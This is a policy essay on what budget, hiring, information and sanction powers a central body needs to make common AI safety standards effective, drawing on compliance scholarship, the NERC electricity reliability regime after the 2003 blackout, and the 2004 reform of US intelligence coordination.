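# Enforcement powers a central body needs to make common AI safety standards effective

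## What makes a common standard binding

A common AI safety standard is a written rule about how all developers should build, test or measure AI systems, whereas a company's own safety policy covers only that company. Governments tend to have a central body write such standards. This may be a regulator with authority over firms, or a coordinating body that tries to align the conduct of agencies, states or firms it does not command. Some central bodies can fine a developer that ignores the standard, but others, such as the American government's AI testing centre, cannot.

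Suppose such a body publishes a standard that requires developers to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and one developer releases a model without doing so. The outcome depends on the body. Perhaps nobody notices, or its staff notice but cannot determine whether the tests the developer did run were good enough. They may determine that and send a letter, which the developer ignores. Or the developer may have to pay a fine or take the model off the market.

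A standard is binding if the people it addresses have a legal duty to follow it. Whether they comply and whether the standard makes anyone safer are separate questions. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states keep treaties, gives examples of how legal force, compliance and effect can differ. American speed limits are law, yet the average driver on an interstate highway goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly tolerate it. The members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement with important human rights provisions, was not legally binding by its own terms, but Chayes and Chayes count the human rights agreements as a group among the catalysts of the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and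 Latin America.

The whaling case is probably the most relevant one for AI, because every developer could pass a required test that misses the danger. Enforcement powers would not correct this, because they only make developers comply with the test.

### Budget, hiring and sanction power

A common standard binds firms only if somebody writes it, observes what firms do, decides whether a given firm has breached it, and penalizes the firm if it has. A body that can impose large fines but has nobody to read the test reports is therefore in much the same position as one that cannot impose fines.

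Budget power is control over money. It can mean that the body has a secure income of its own to pay for drafting, inspections and lawyers. It can also mean a say in the budgets of the organisations the body coordinates. This second kind gives the body more influence over compliance, because it can withhold funds from an agency that ignores it or give an agency the money it needs to comply.

Hiring power is the ability to recruit, pay and keep the staff the work needs, or a say in who gets appointed at the organisations the body coordinates. It matters most for observing breaches and ruling on them, because this work requires people who understand the technology and can defend their judgement against the firm's own experts. Besides having enough staff, the body needs flexibility in how it uses them. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, describe a government department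 whose inflexible use of its staff and resources left it less able to adjust its inspections.

Sanction power is the legal ability to penalize non-compliance, for example with a fine, a suspension or a ban on sale. Sanctions are the last step of enforcement, but firms that expect them will behave differently at the earlier steps.

A body also needs some right to information, because even a well-paid inspector cannot observe what a firm may lawfully keep secret. Formal powers limit what a body can do, but how fully it uses them depends partly on who governs at the time. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how regulators get firms to obey, gives two American examples from the 1980s. The Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak, but by 1984 they were 30 per cent above that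 peak. The Act was in force throughout, and the difference came from a political push for deregulation and the backlash against it. The workplace safety agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second, 14 of them above $1 million, although it suffered severe staff cuts during his presidency.

### Hamilton's argument from the requisitions

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for sanctions in *The Federalist 15*, a newspaper essay of December 1787 that urged New Yorkers to accept the proposed American constitution. He argued that a law must carry a penalty for disobedience, and that without one its commands amount to "nothing more than advice or recommendation".

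Hamilton's evidence was the Confederation, the loose union that the thirteen states had formed before the Constitution. Its Congress could decide how much money and how many men each state owed and send the state a requisition for them, but it could not raise either from individual citizens. The requisitions were binding law in theory, but the states met or disregarded them as they pleased. In a later essay, Hamilton added that Congress had no power to punish disobedience, even with fines.

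According to Publius, the system failed gradually. The states complied unequally at first, and then those that had paid most asked why they should carry more than their share of a common burden. He thought people were too selfish to resist this reasoning. One state after another withdrew its support, until Congress could barely keep up the formalities of administration. On this account, when there is no penalty, some members escape their obligations, and members who had been willing to comply then have a reason to stop.

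Hamilton's account is limited as evidence because he was campaigning and gave no figures for what any state owed or paid. Some states may have been short of money, in which case a penalty would have achieved less than he implied. But the mechanism he described does not depend on the figures, and it applies wherever compliance is burdensome and each party can see what the others do.

Hamilton wanted the union to legislate for individual citizens instead of states, because adding penalties to laws addressed to states would not be enough. He pointed out that a court can enforce its judgment against a person, but only an army can compel a state that refuses to obey. The same distinction applies to central bodies that set AI standards. A national regulator that addresses companies has the kind of power Hamilton wanted for the union, since courts can fine a company and collect the money. A body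 that addresses government departments or sovereign states is closer to the old Congress, and giving it a formal power to fine may not change much.

### The deterrence condition

That leaves the question of how large a penalty has to be. The usual answer from economics treats the firm as a calculator of profit. A firm of this sort complies when

p × F > S

where p is the probability that the regulator detects the breach and punishes it, F is the size of the penalty, and S is what the firm saves by not complying.

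A hypothetical developer would save $10 million by skipping a set of required tests. The fine is $50 million and the regulator catches one such breach in ten, so the expected cost of skipping the tests is $5 million and the developer skips them. If the regulator hires more inspectors and catches one breach in four, the expected cost rises to $12.5 million and the developer runs the tests. The break-even detection rate is 20 per cent. At the old rate of 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to have the same effect. A legislature can therefore deter breaches by funding more inspectors if it is reluctant to impose heavy penalties, or by raising fines if it is reluctant to pay for staff.

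The example overstates the regulator's ability to deter breaches, because detecting a breach does not guarantee a penalty. Vague drafting lowers p, just as a shortage of inspectors does, because developers can dispute what the standard meant. If the regulator catches a quarter of all breaches but half of those cases fail in such disputes, then p is 12.5 per cent, the expected cost is $6.25 million, and the developer again has an incentive to skip the tests.

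Good drafting can also raise compliance. Chayes and Chayes describe the long effort to stop oil tankers from discharging oil at sea along with their ballast water. From 1954 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage. The international maritime body repeatedly tightened the limits, but this had only a modest effect because captains were hard to monitor in mid-ocean. In 1978 it instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were costly, but shipping authorities could easily check for them, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Politics had also shifted, as the big oil companies had stopped siding with the shipping industry. Similarly, it is easier to check whether an AI developer has filed specified test results before release than whether it has tested "adequately".

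The condition leaves out uncertainty, reputation and delay. Firms face a range of possible sanctions, some likelier than others, and Ayres and Braithwaite observe that even a large company with the best lawyers will find those odds expensive to work out, which gives the regulator some room to bluff. Firms also care about their reputations. Executives whose corporations had been through public scandals told Braithwaite and a colleague that they cared deeply about the bad publicity, even though it had seldom seriously damaged profits. And a firm may gain by stalling. If it can put off compliance while it negotiates, with no added penalty for the delay, holding out can be rational even when the final penalty exceeds the cost of complying.

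### Confusion, incapacity and undemanding rules

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption. Nobody has found a way to measure the overall rate of compliance with international law, and the rival view, that states break their agreements whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes do claim that deliberate violation is infrequent and that most apparent breaches have more ordinary causes.

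One cause of noncompliance is ambiguity. The world trade rules of the 1970s prohibited import quotas, so American trade lawyers arranged for Japanese steel producers to limit their own sales to the United States, nominally by choice. It is not obvious whether that broke the rules. Another cause is lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met the duty to report their annual consumption of those chemicals. Most of the missing reports were from developing countries that could not produce the data without technical help. A third cause is time, since large changes in an economy take years and a country assessed partway through will appear to be disobeying.

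If this is right, fines are mostly the wrong tool. Chayes and Chayes recommend better procedures for settling disputes about meaning, technical and financial help for those who lack capacity, and openness about who is doing what. A process they call jawboning underlies these measures. The other parties ask a suspected violator for its reasons and rebut them one by one until it must either conform or openly break the rule. Their main example is a Soviet radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which was in the wrong place under a 1972 treaty on missile defences. After years of argument the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to remove the station. But coercion played a larger part in their cases than their conclusions suggest. The United States had also tied progress on later arms agreements to the outcome at Krasnoyarsk. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling when the United States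 threatened trade sanctions, after long efforts at persuasion had failed.

The strongest reply is that good compliance without enforcement may show only that the rules required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely negotiate rules that they expect to break.

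Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each impose tariffs of 100 per cent and consider cutting them together. Each is better off if both cut, but each is tempted to cheat. The only punishment for a breach is that both return to high tariffs for a number of periods. With the values they chose, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain the treaty. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but the result follows the same deterrence condition. The violator must lose at least as much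 from the penalty as it gains from the violation, and S rises as a rule becomes more demanding.

History gives this view some support. World trade rules became both more ambitious and more enforceable in the Uruguay Round of negotiations. Under the old system, the accused state could veto a ruling against it, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization made authorisation close to automatic. The ambitious naval treaty that the great powers concluded in Washington after the First World War had weak enforcement, and there was a great deal of cheating. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced, which ambiguity can hardly explain. The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War fit this view less well, because they were deep but made little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the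 Soviet system against which one would measure their depth had ceased to exist. That may be true, but answers of this kind make a theory hard to refute. They also concede that their argument loses its force if regulation seldom involves a real temptation to cheat.

In AI, the two accounts probably apply to different organizations. The largest developers are rich and technically able, so lack of capacity is a poor excuse for them, though they could fairly complain of ambiguity because the field is young and people disagree about what a good test is. A small agency told to follow a new AI standard without extra money is much more like the developing countries that could not count their chemicals. The warning about depth applies to both. A standard that merely wrote down the tests developers already run would get excellent compliance without sanctions, but this would not show whether they would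 obey a rule that delayed a profitable release by six months.

### Persuasion first, with penalties behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite try to use both accounts. Much of their evidence comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork with inspectors and managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found that for-profit nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers explained that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Some managers talked about responsibility but did not act on it. Often the same manager acted both ways, depending on the day and on how the inspector behaved.

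A regulator that starts with punishment makes its own job harder. Court cases use up money that could have gone to inspections. Managers who thought of themselves as conscientious take offence and do only what they must. Firms look for loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and firms then look for loopholes in the new rules. But if a regulator relies on persuasion alone, firms that care only about money will take advantage of it. The proposed approach is for the regulator to cooperate with a firm until it cheats, punish it when it does, and forgive it once it reforms.

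The regulator needs a graduated set of sanctions, which Ayres and Braithwaite draw as a pyramid because most enforcement should happen at the bottom. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion and moves to a warning letter, then to a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of it. The intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. Some agencies have only one serious power, such as taking a television station off the air, and firms know that it is too drastic to use for almost any ordinary offence. A severe law can therefore produce weak regulation because, in the deterrence condition, the penalty F is enormous but the probability p of incurring it is close to zero.

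A second pyramid applies to whole industries. At its base, an industry regulates itself. If that fails, the state moves to what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, where each firm writes its own rules and the state approves them, then enforces them if the firm does not. Above that come ordinary government rules with discretionary penalties, and then rules with automatic penalties. The prospect of moving up gives trade associations a reason to discipline members whose conduct might bring harsher regulation on the whole industry.

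Voluntary compliance may depend on a credible threat of sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, drawn from his experience at the American price-control office during the Second World War. About 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. The exact shares are unreliable because they are one official's impression, but the pattern matches Hamilton's account of the paying states. Chayes and Chayes disagree in part, since they think that most parties keep complying despite considerable cheating by others and that a regime collapses only past some tipping point. On environmental law, which has a long enforcement record, Rechtschaffen (2000) concludes that deterrence works and that compliance suffers where meaningful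 sanctions are missing, though he also wants regulators to give firms more help in complying.

Ayres and Braithwaite admit that starting with persuasion will fail with a purely profit-seeking firm that meets the regulator only once, because such a firm has no future dealings to protect. It may also fail with an owner so hostile to regulation that fines do not deter him, in which case the regulator needs a sanction that stops the activity, such as revoking the licence. Waiting for a breach before getting tough also means accepting the first one. That may be tolerable in a nursing home, where the regulator can usually put things right on the next visit, but it is much less so if the breach is the release of an AI model that can do serious harm and that nobody can recall. The Australian agencies that Braithwaite and his colleagues classified included drug and motor vehicle regulators that rarely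 punished anyone but could refuse to let a product onto the market. A regulator would need a similar power to block the release of the most dangerous models, while persuasion and graduated fines could still govern the rest of a developer's conduct.

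## Electricity reliability in the United States: the same body before and after it could fine

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), formerly the North American Electric Reliability Council, is a non-governmental organisation that writes technical rules for the power grid of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. The industry founded it in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast. Its rules were voluntary until June 2007. Since then, American utilities have been legally required to follow them, and NERC can fine those that do not. NERC is essentially the same body as before and oversees the same industry, which makes it a good case for studying what the power to fine adds, although its funding and the wording of its rules changed at about the same time.

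Electricity flows along every available path between power stations and customers, so a fault in one company's area can cut off customers several states away. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires them to run the system so that it would survive the sudden loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to make the system safe against the next one. A company that saves money on monitoring equipment, staff training or tree trimming puts part of the risk on its neighbours. Before 2007, NERC relied on peer pressure and the companies' shared interest in a working grid to prevent this.

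### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, and parts of the United States did not get it back for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States alone.

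The investigators traced the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. At 15:05 its grid was still within NERC's limits and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Within an hour FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's monitoring computers had also failed, and its operators did not understand how weak the system had become. They did not make it safe within 30 minutes or properly warn their neighbours. Shortly after 16:00 the failure spread beyond Ohio.

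NERC identified seven violations of its policies. Four were FirstEnergy's, including the missed 30-minute limit and the failure to warn other companies. The other three concerned the regional coordinators, organisations that monitor the grids of many utilities. FirstEnergy's coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was using out-of-date readings to track a live system. It also lacked full authority over FirstEnergy, because the utility had not signed the agreement that would have granted that authority. The Task Force thought the coordinator should have issued instructions anyway.

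Fines would have done little about some of the other failings, because NERC had no clear rule for FirstEnergy to break. Its policies set no requirements for tree trimming and no detailed requirements for testing control room computers. Their wording on voltage was so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could treat inadequate practices as acceptable. NERC and the industry knew that some standards were vague but had been slow to fix them. The Task Force blamed the industry at least as much as NERC, because industry members drafted the standards and voted on them.

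The lack of sanctions affected NERC's audits more directly. The audits were irregular and varied greatly from region to region, and a company that failed one did not have to correct the fault. An auditor could therefore have found FirstEnergy's weaknesses before August 2003, and the company could have left them uncorrected.

The Task Force made 46 recommendations, and the first was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for non-compliance. It claimed only that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout" in 2003. It also described two partial substitutes for legal penalties. Many companies in the West had put a duty to follow reliability standards into their wholesale power contracts, and in the Northeast a company that broke the rules faced increasing scrutiny from its peers and the public. Both had helped, but neither covered the whole continent.

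Before the blackout, the *National Electricity Reliability Act*, a House bill in the 2001–2002 Congress, would have created an electric reliability organisation under federal oversight. Congress did not pass such a law until July 2005, almost two years after the blackout.

### How section 215 works

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. For reliability purposes, it put every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system (roughly, the high-voltage lines and the power stations that keep them stable) under the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent federal agency that oversees interstate electricity. Under section 215, FERC certifies a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards rather than writing them itself. That organisation must be independent of the companies it oversees, but it must also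 give them a fair part in choosing its directors and a balanced say in its committees. FERC certified NERC in 2006. NERC remained outside the government, with a legal form similar to that of the securities industry's regulator.

A new standard starts with a formal request, which a NERC committee authorises. A team drawn largely from the industry writes a draft, NERC publishes it for comment, and industry members vote on it. NERC then files the resulting standard with FERC.

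FERC may approve the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, in the public interest and not unduly discriminatory. It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how the standard would affect competition. This exception is sensible because established companies could otherwise write safety rules that mainly inconvenience their rivals. If FERC rejects a standard, it must send it back to NERC because it cannot rewrite the text itself. If FERC approves the standard, it takes effect and everyone it covers must comply.

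FERC can also give NERC further instructions when it approves standards. It recently approved 11 updated cybersecurity standards that let companies use alternative protective measures in some cases. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, FERC directed NERC to make sure that companies use those alternatives consistently.

NERC delegates much of the auditing and enforcement to six regional bodies. When one of them suspects a violation, it notifies the company and offers a hearing. If the finding stands, the penalty may be a fine or a limit on what the company may do. NERC files a notice of penalty and the record of the case with FERC, and the penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after the filing. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and FERC can also begin one itself. FERC may confirm, change or cancel the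 penalty, or return the case to NERC. The penalty is not suspended during a review unless FERC orders it.

FERC gives the maximum civil penalty under the 2005 Act as $1 million for each day a violation continues. Inflation adjustments have since raised that limit. A penalty must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix it.

FERC can investigate and penalize a company on its own initiative, without waiting for NERC, and it can order compliance when a company is about to commit a violation. It can also take action against NERC or a regional body that fails to do its job. But neither FERC nor NERC can use section 215 to order anyone to build a power station or a transmission line, even if the lack of one is the main threat to reliability.

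### The charge on electricity users

Before the Act, NERC had a budget of $13 million a year. Utilities and other market participants paid dues to ten regional councils, which passed some of the money on to NERC. The Task Force thought this exposed NERC to the influence of the companies it was supposed to oversee and made it hard for it to act forcefully. It recommended funding NERC through a surcharge on transmission rates instead, supervised by regulators. Customers would barely notice the difference, because their bills already included the dues.

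Section 215 adopted much the same idea. NERC must divide its charges fairly among the end users of electricity. It collects them as assessments from utilities and similar companies, and customers ultimately bear the cost. FERC reviews the budgets each year. WECC, the regional body for the West, reports that FERC accepted the 2026 budgets of NERC and all six regional bodies on 30 October. FERC has a similar source of income. In its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), collections fully offset its $520 million appropriation, leaving no net cost to taxpayers.

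NERC is now much larger than it was when it failed to prevent the blackout. Its assessments were $78 million in 2022, six times its whole budget at the time of the Task Force, before allowing for inflation. It plans to raise them by 10.3 per cent in each year from 2027 to 2029, to $153 million, which implies roughly $114 million for 2026. The entire system, including the regional bodies, had a budget of $279.3 million in 2024, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves ERO 2024 Budgets*. NERC also has more freedom in hiring than a federal agency because it is outside the government and not bound by federal pay scales.

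The companies that fund NERC still complain about the cost. In comments on the 2027 budget, the American Public Power Association (2026) and two allied groups asked NERC to keep annual increases slightly below 10 per cent, postpone less important work and show what improvement each large investment would bring. They also suspected that some of NERC's cybersecurity spending duplicates work by federal agencies. These requests are reasonable, and the groups do not oppose higher spending where reliability justifies it. Unlike the old regional councils, however, they can only object to a budget, which NERC's board and FERC then decide.

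Fines contribute very little to this income. Texas RE (2026), the regional body for most of Texas, budgeted for $19.8 million from assessments and about $430,000 from penalties in 2026. This is probably good, because a body that depended on fines would have a reason to look for trivial violations and would lose income whenever compliance improved.

### Results since 2007

Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, has said that the 2005 Act improved reliability "dramatically", according to the American Public Power Association. He may be right, but he was judging his own organisation, and large blackouts are too rare to test his claim. The Northeast went 35 years under the voluntary system, from 1968 to 2003, without a blackout on the scale of the one in 2003, and the mandatory system has existed for less than 20 years.

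Contact between trees and lines would be a better measure, because it happens more often and the standards address it directly. Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of fines. NERC had no specific rule on tree trimming in 2003, so when the standards became mandatory, the industry got a clear requirement and, at nearly the same time, a penalty for ignoring it. A utility might have trimmed more trees because a rule now specified how much clearance a line needed, or because it had just seen what happened to FirstEnergy.

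Much else changed in those years. NERC adopted its own programme of corrections in February 2004, before any law required it. The Task Force also called for better operator training, better monitoring tools and faster exchange of data between control rooms, all of which could reduce blackouts without fines. NERC's growing budget also paid for more work. The improvement, however large, should therefore be attributed to all these changes together, including the power to fine.

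The fines that companies pay are often small. RTO Insider, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that the utility AES Indiana was to pay $90,000 for violations of NERC standards. By the deterrence condition, a fine of that size would deter only a company that saves less than $90,000 by violating the standards, even if it were certain to be caught. Small fines may still work if they come with an order to correct the fault and the prospect of far larger penalties for refusing, which is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. A low total of fines, by itself, could mean either that companies comply well or that auditors are lenient.

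The clearest gain is that audit findings can now be enforced. In 2003, a utility could continue practices that auditors had found inadequate. Now the same finding can lead to a penalty, and FERC can order the utility to comply. This fixes one of the weaknesses the Task Force found, whether or not it has reduced the number of blackouts.

### Winter preparation as a second comparison

Power stations can fail in severe cold when pipes and instruments freeze, which tends to happen just as people turn up their heating. In February 2011 a freeze disabled many power stations in Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators had to cut off customers to keep the system running. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and recommended that owners protect their equipment against cold. NERC published guidance on how to do so, but owners did not have to follow it.

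Ten years later, in February 2021, a longer and more severe storm hit Texas and neighbouring states. Power stations froze again, others ran short of gas, and millions of people lost power, many for days. FERC has since approved mandatory standards under which owners of power stations must prepare for cold weather.

This comparison is in one respect cleaner than the 2003 blackout. No rule clearly covered several of FirstEnergy's failings, but in 2021 the owners had known for a decade what the investigators wanted them to do. Cost is a more plausible explanation than lack of knowledge, since winter protection is an expense every year and the worst storms are rare. The guidance was not enough to prevent the failures, but it may have had some effect, because some owners did prepare voluntarily and the 2021 storm was harsher than the earlier one.

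Early results under the mandatory standards are encouraging. FERC, NERC and the regional bodies reviewed the grid's performance during two winter storms in early 2026, Fern and Gianna, and found no significant disruptions, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026). Power station outages were about as large as in the cold weather of January 2025 but smaller than in the winter storms before it.

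The review lists the cold-weather standards as one of several causes of the improvement. Owners had also committed power stations earlier, operators could see conditions better, and the Secretary of Energy had issued emergency orders that made extra generation available. Storms also differ in severity. Texas passed its own law on winter preparation after 2021, so improvements there may be due as much to the state as to NERC. The reviewers were also assessing a system they run themselves, though they acknowledged its problems. Robb said several difficulties had brought the grid "close to the edge".

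NERC has no authority over one of those difficulties, the supply of gas that many power stations burn, because section 215 covers only the bulk power system. NERC can require the owner of a gas-fired power station to insulate its pipes, but it cannot require a gas producer to protect the wells that supply it. A power station could comply with every cold-weather standard and still produce no electricity if its gas supply fails in a severe storm. The review therefore recommends more gas infrastructure and better communication between the gas and electricity industries.

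### Slow drafting and the power to order a standard

Critics object that an industry which writes its own rules will write them slowly and leniently. The Task Force described NERC's drafting process as lengthy in 2004, and drafting remained slow after the standards became mandatory. The change may even have slowed it further, because companies have more reason to argue over a rule's wording once violating it can lead to a fine. RTO Insider reported that when FERC approved the system's 2024 budgets, Commissioner James Danly called for "a significant improvement in … speed and agility".

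It is harder to measure how lenient the standards are. Industry members vote on drafts, so they are likely to prefer requirements that most of them already meet. Downs and colleagues would predict good compliance with such standards, with or without fines. FERC can refuse a weak standard, which gives some protection, but a refusal does not by itself produce a stronger one.

Under Section 215, FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, and FERC's regulations allow it to set a deadline. The industry still drafts the standard, but it can no longer avoid a subject by never drafting one.

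FERC used this power on 16 July 2026 in an order about data centres. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) cites several disturbances in which large computing sites caused or contributed to grid instability. One of NERC's committees had already authorised a new standard in March, and NERC had said it intended to file the first rules by the end of the year. FERC made that deadline, 31 December 2026, compulsory. It praised NERC's plan but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

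In the order, FERC also told NERC to revise its criteria for registration. NERC enforces its standards against registered companies, and data centre operators have mostly not been registered, so a new standard for data centres could otherwise apply to hardly any of them. NERC must also report by 1 March 2027 on its plans for further standards, which lets FERC keep pressing for them without having to decide now what they should all contain.

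Standards can take years to arrive even when FERC orders them. In 2023 FERC issued Order No. 901, on the reliability of solar farms, wind farms and other sources that connect to the grid through power electronics. NERC filed some of the resulting standards about two years later, on 4 November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Approves Solar-Wind Modeling Rules to Prevent Blackouts*, and the Federal Register (2026) carried a notice on them in February 2026. NERC had filed other standards under the same order earlier. Some of the delay was probably justified, since these are difficult technical standards and a badly drafted one would be hard to enforce. The deadline for data centres is much tighter, at five and a half months from the order, but it helped that NERC was already working on the subject. That deadline is also only for filing, and FERC must still approve what NERC submits.

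A body that relied on AI developers to draft common safety tests would need at least FERC's power to choose the subject and set the deadline. It would probably also need the power, which FERC lacks, to impose a temporary rule of its own if the draft is late or too weak. A two-year wait for some of the standards on solar and wind farms was probably a tolerable risk for the grid. But an AI developer may release several generations of models in two years, and the test could then be for systems that nobody uses any more.

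## United States intelligence: a coordinator with little control over budgets and appointments

NERC can fine utilities because they are companies with their own money. Fining a government agency would only move public money between accounts and leave the agency with less to spend on its job, so a body that coordinates agencies needs another way to make them follow its priorities and standards. The American intelligence agencies have had a coordinator since 1947, and Congress strengthened the post in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 2004 change allows another before-and-after comparison, this time of powers over budgets and appointments.

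### The Director of Central Intelligence

From 1947 to 2004 the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), advised the president on intelligence, and headed the intelligence community, which consisted of the CIA and the intelligence agencies and offices of other departments. Most of the community's money and staff were in the Defense Department. That department included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the agencies that run spy satellites and analyse their images. *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (Best and Cumming, 2011), a report by Congress's research service, cites an estimate that the Secretary of Defense controlled 85 per cent of the intelligence budget.

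The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) had considerable formal powers. According to a chapter from an official commission, published by the government's printing office (GPO), he approved the agencies' budgets, had to agree before they used funds for a new purpose, and could shift staff and money to meet unexpected needs. But Best and Cumming point out that the affected agencies could block such shifts by objecting.

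Caryn Wagner managed budgets for the last DCI and then became the first chief financial officer under his successor. In *Managing IC Resources Before and After IRTPA*, Wagner (2024) recalls that the Defense Department usually accepted the DCI's budget decisions, but some disputes, often over expensive satellites, had to go to the White House. Five other departments had intelligence offices whose budgets ran on different timetables, so the DCI's staff spent little time trying to influence them. Even the CIA, which the DCI ran, could block almost any change it disliked by lobbying him. She says the DCI had no influence over the money once Congress had appropriated it, which would mean that his formal right to approve new uses of funds had little effect.

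He was also short of staff for this work. His coordinating office relied on people on loan from the agencies, which left many posts empty. Wagner thinks the worst result was a lack of expertise on specific programmes. An agency could therefore defend its budget to officials who knew much less about it.

### Tenet's memo of December 1998

On 4 December 1998 the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, issued a directive about al-Qaeda, which had bombed two American embassies in East Africa that August. "We are at war," he wrote. "I want no resources or people spared in this effort". He meant this for the CIA and the rest of the intelligence community. According to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the memo had little overall effect on either.

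Tenet had addressed the memo only to CIA officials and to his deputy for community management, who faxed a version to the heads of the major agencies. The director of the NSA believed it applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that Tenet wanted the other agencies to do more.

This was partly bad communication, which a clearer memo and a few telephone calls might have fixed without a new law. The Commission saw a deeper problem in the DCI having to direct agencies he did not control. He did not receive the money for their work and knew little about how they spent it. Even if the director of the NSA had read the memo as an order, he could have left his budget unchanged, and Tenet would have had to take the matter to the Secretary of Defense or the president.

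But Tenet also made choices of his own. He told the Commission that his strategy for a war on terrorism was to rebuild the CIA as a whole, and some officials pointed out that this might leave the most urgent work without the support it needed. The CIA's inspector general similarly claimed in a draft report that Tenet had focused too much on the CIA. Tenet "categorically" rejected this in his *Response to Inspector General's 9/11 Accountability Final Draft Report*, which the CIA (2015) later released. He also wrote that his assistant director for collection had, at his direction, been pressing several agencies since early 1998 to gather more on al-Qaeda. Tenet and the inspector general could both be right, since the agencies may have collected more without changing their budgets or priorities much.

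A year after the memo, the agencies worked together for a few weeks. Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to blow up Los Angeles airport. The arrests were in all the major news, and the public was already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the millennium. Information reached local police and airport managers who had never seen such material. Even the FBI, which at other times shared almost nothing, shared freely. This happened without anyone gaining new powers, but the government relaxed after the alert and most of the sharing stopped.

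### What the Commission proposed and what Congress enacted

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) lacked three powers that any chief executive needs: control of the money, the ability to hire and fire senior managers, and the ability to set common standards for personnel and information systems. It also found that existing penalties discouraged sharing, because officials risked criminal, civil or administrative sanctions for giving information to the wrong person but faced no punishment for withholding it.

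The Commission proposed a National Intelligence Director, separate from the head of the CIA, who would receive the whole national intelligence budget as a single appropriation and distribute it among the agencies. The director could move funds between them as priorities changed. The director would approve the candidates to lead the main agencies, submit their names to the president, and set policies on training and information sharing. The Commission admitted that a director without an agency of their own might have a weaker base of support.

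The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2002) and its House counterpart noted that some of the most significant reform proposals since 1947 had never taken effect. The Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, feared that a stronger director would take power from his department. The CIA also opposed the change. In the *Interview with Michael J. Morell and Andrew Makridis* (2024), Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, recalls the view at the CIA that the DCI already had the authority he needed and could generally get the agencies to support important work. Wagner's account of the budget disputes makes that view hard to accept in full.

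Congress passed a compromise, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, in December 2004. It created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI), to whom the head of the CIA now reports. The act did not create a single appropriation for intelligence, because that would have meant publishing the total intelligence budget, which President Bush and others opposed. The comparison below draws mainly on Best and Cumming.

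| Power | DCI, before the 2004 Act | DNI, under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Helped to develop it | Develops and determines it |
| Release of funds | No say outside the CIA | Directs the White House budget office and can withhold funds |
| Moving money | Only if those affected did not object | After consulting them, within caps |
| Moving staff | Only if those affected did not object, for up to one year | For up to two years, under jointly agreed procedures |
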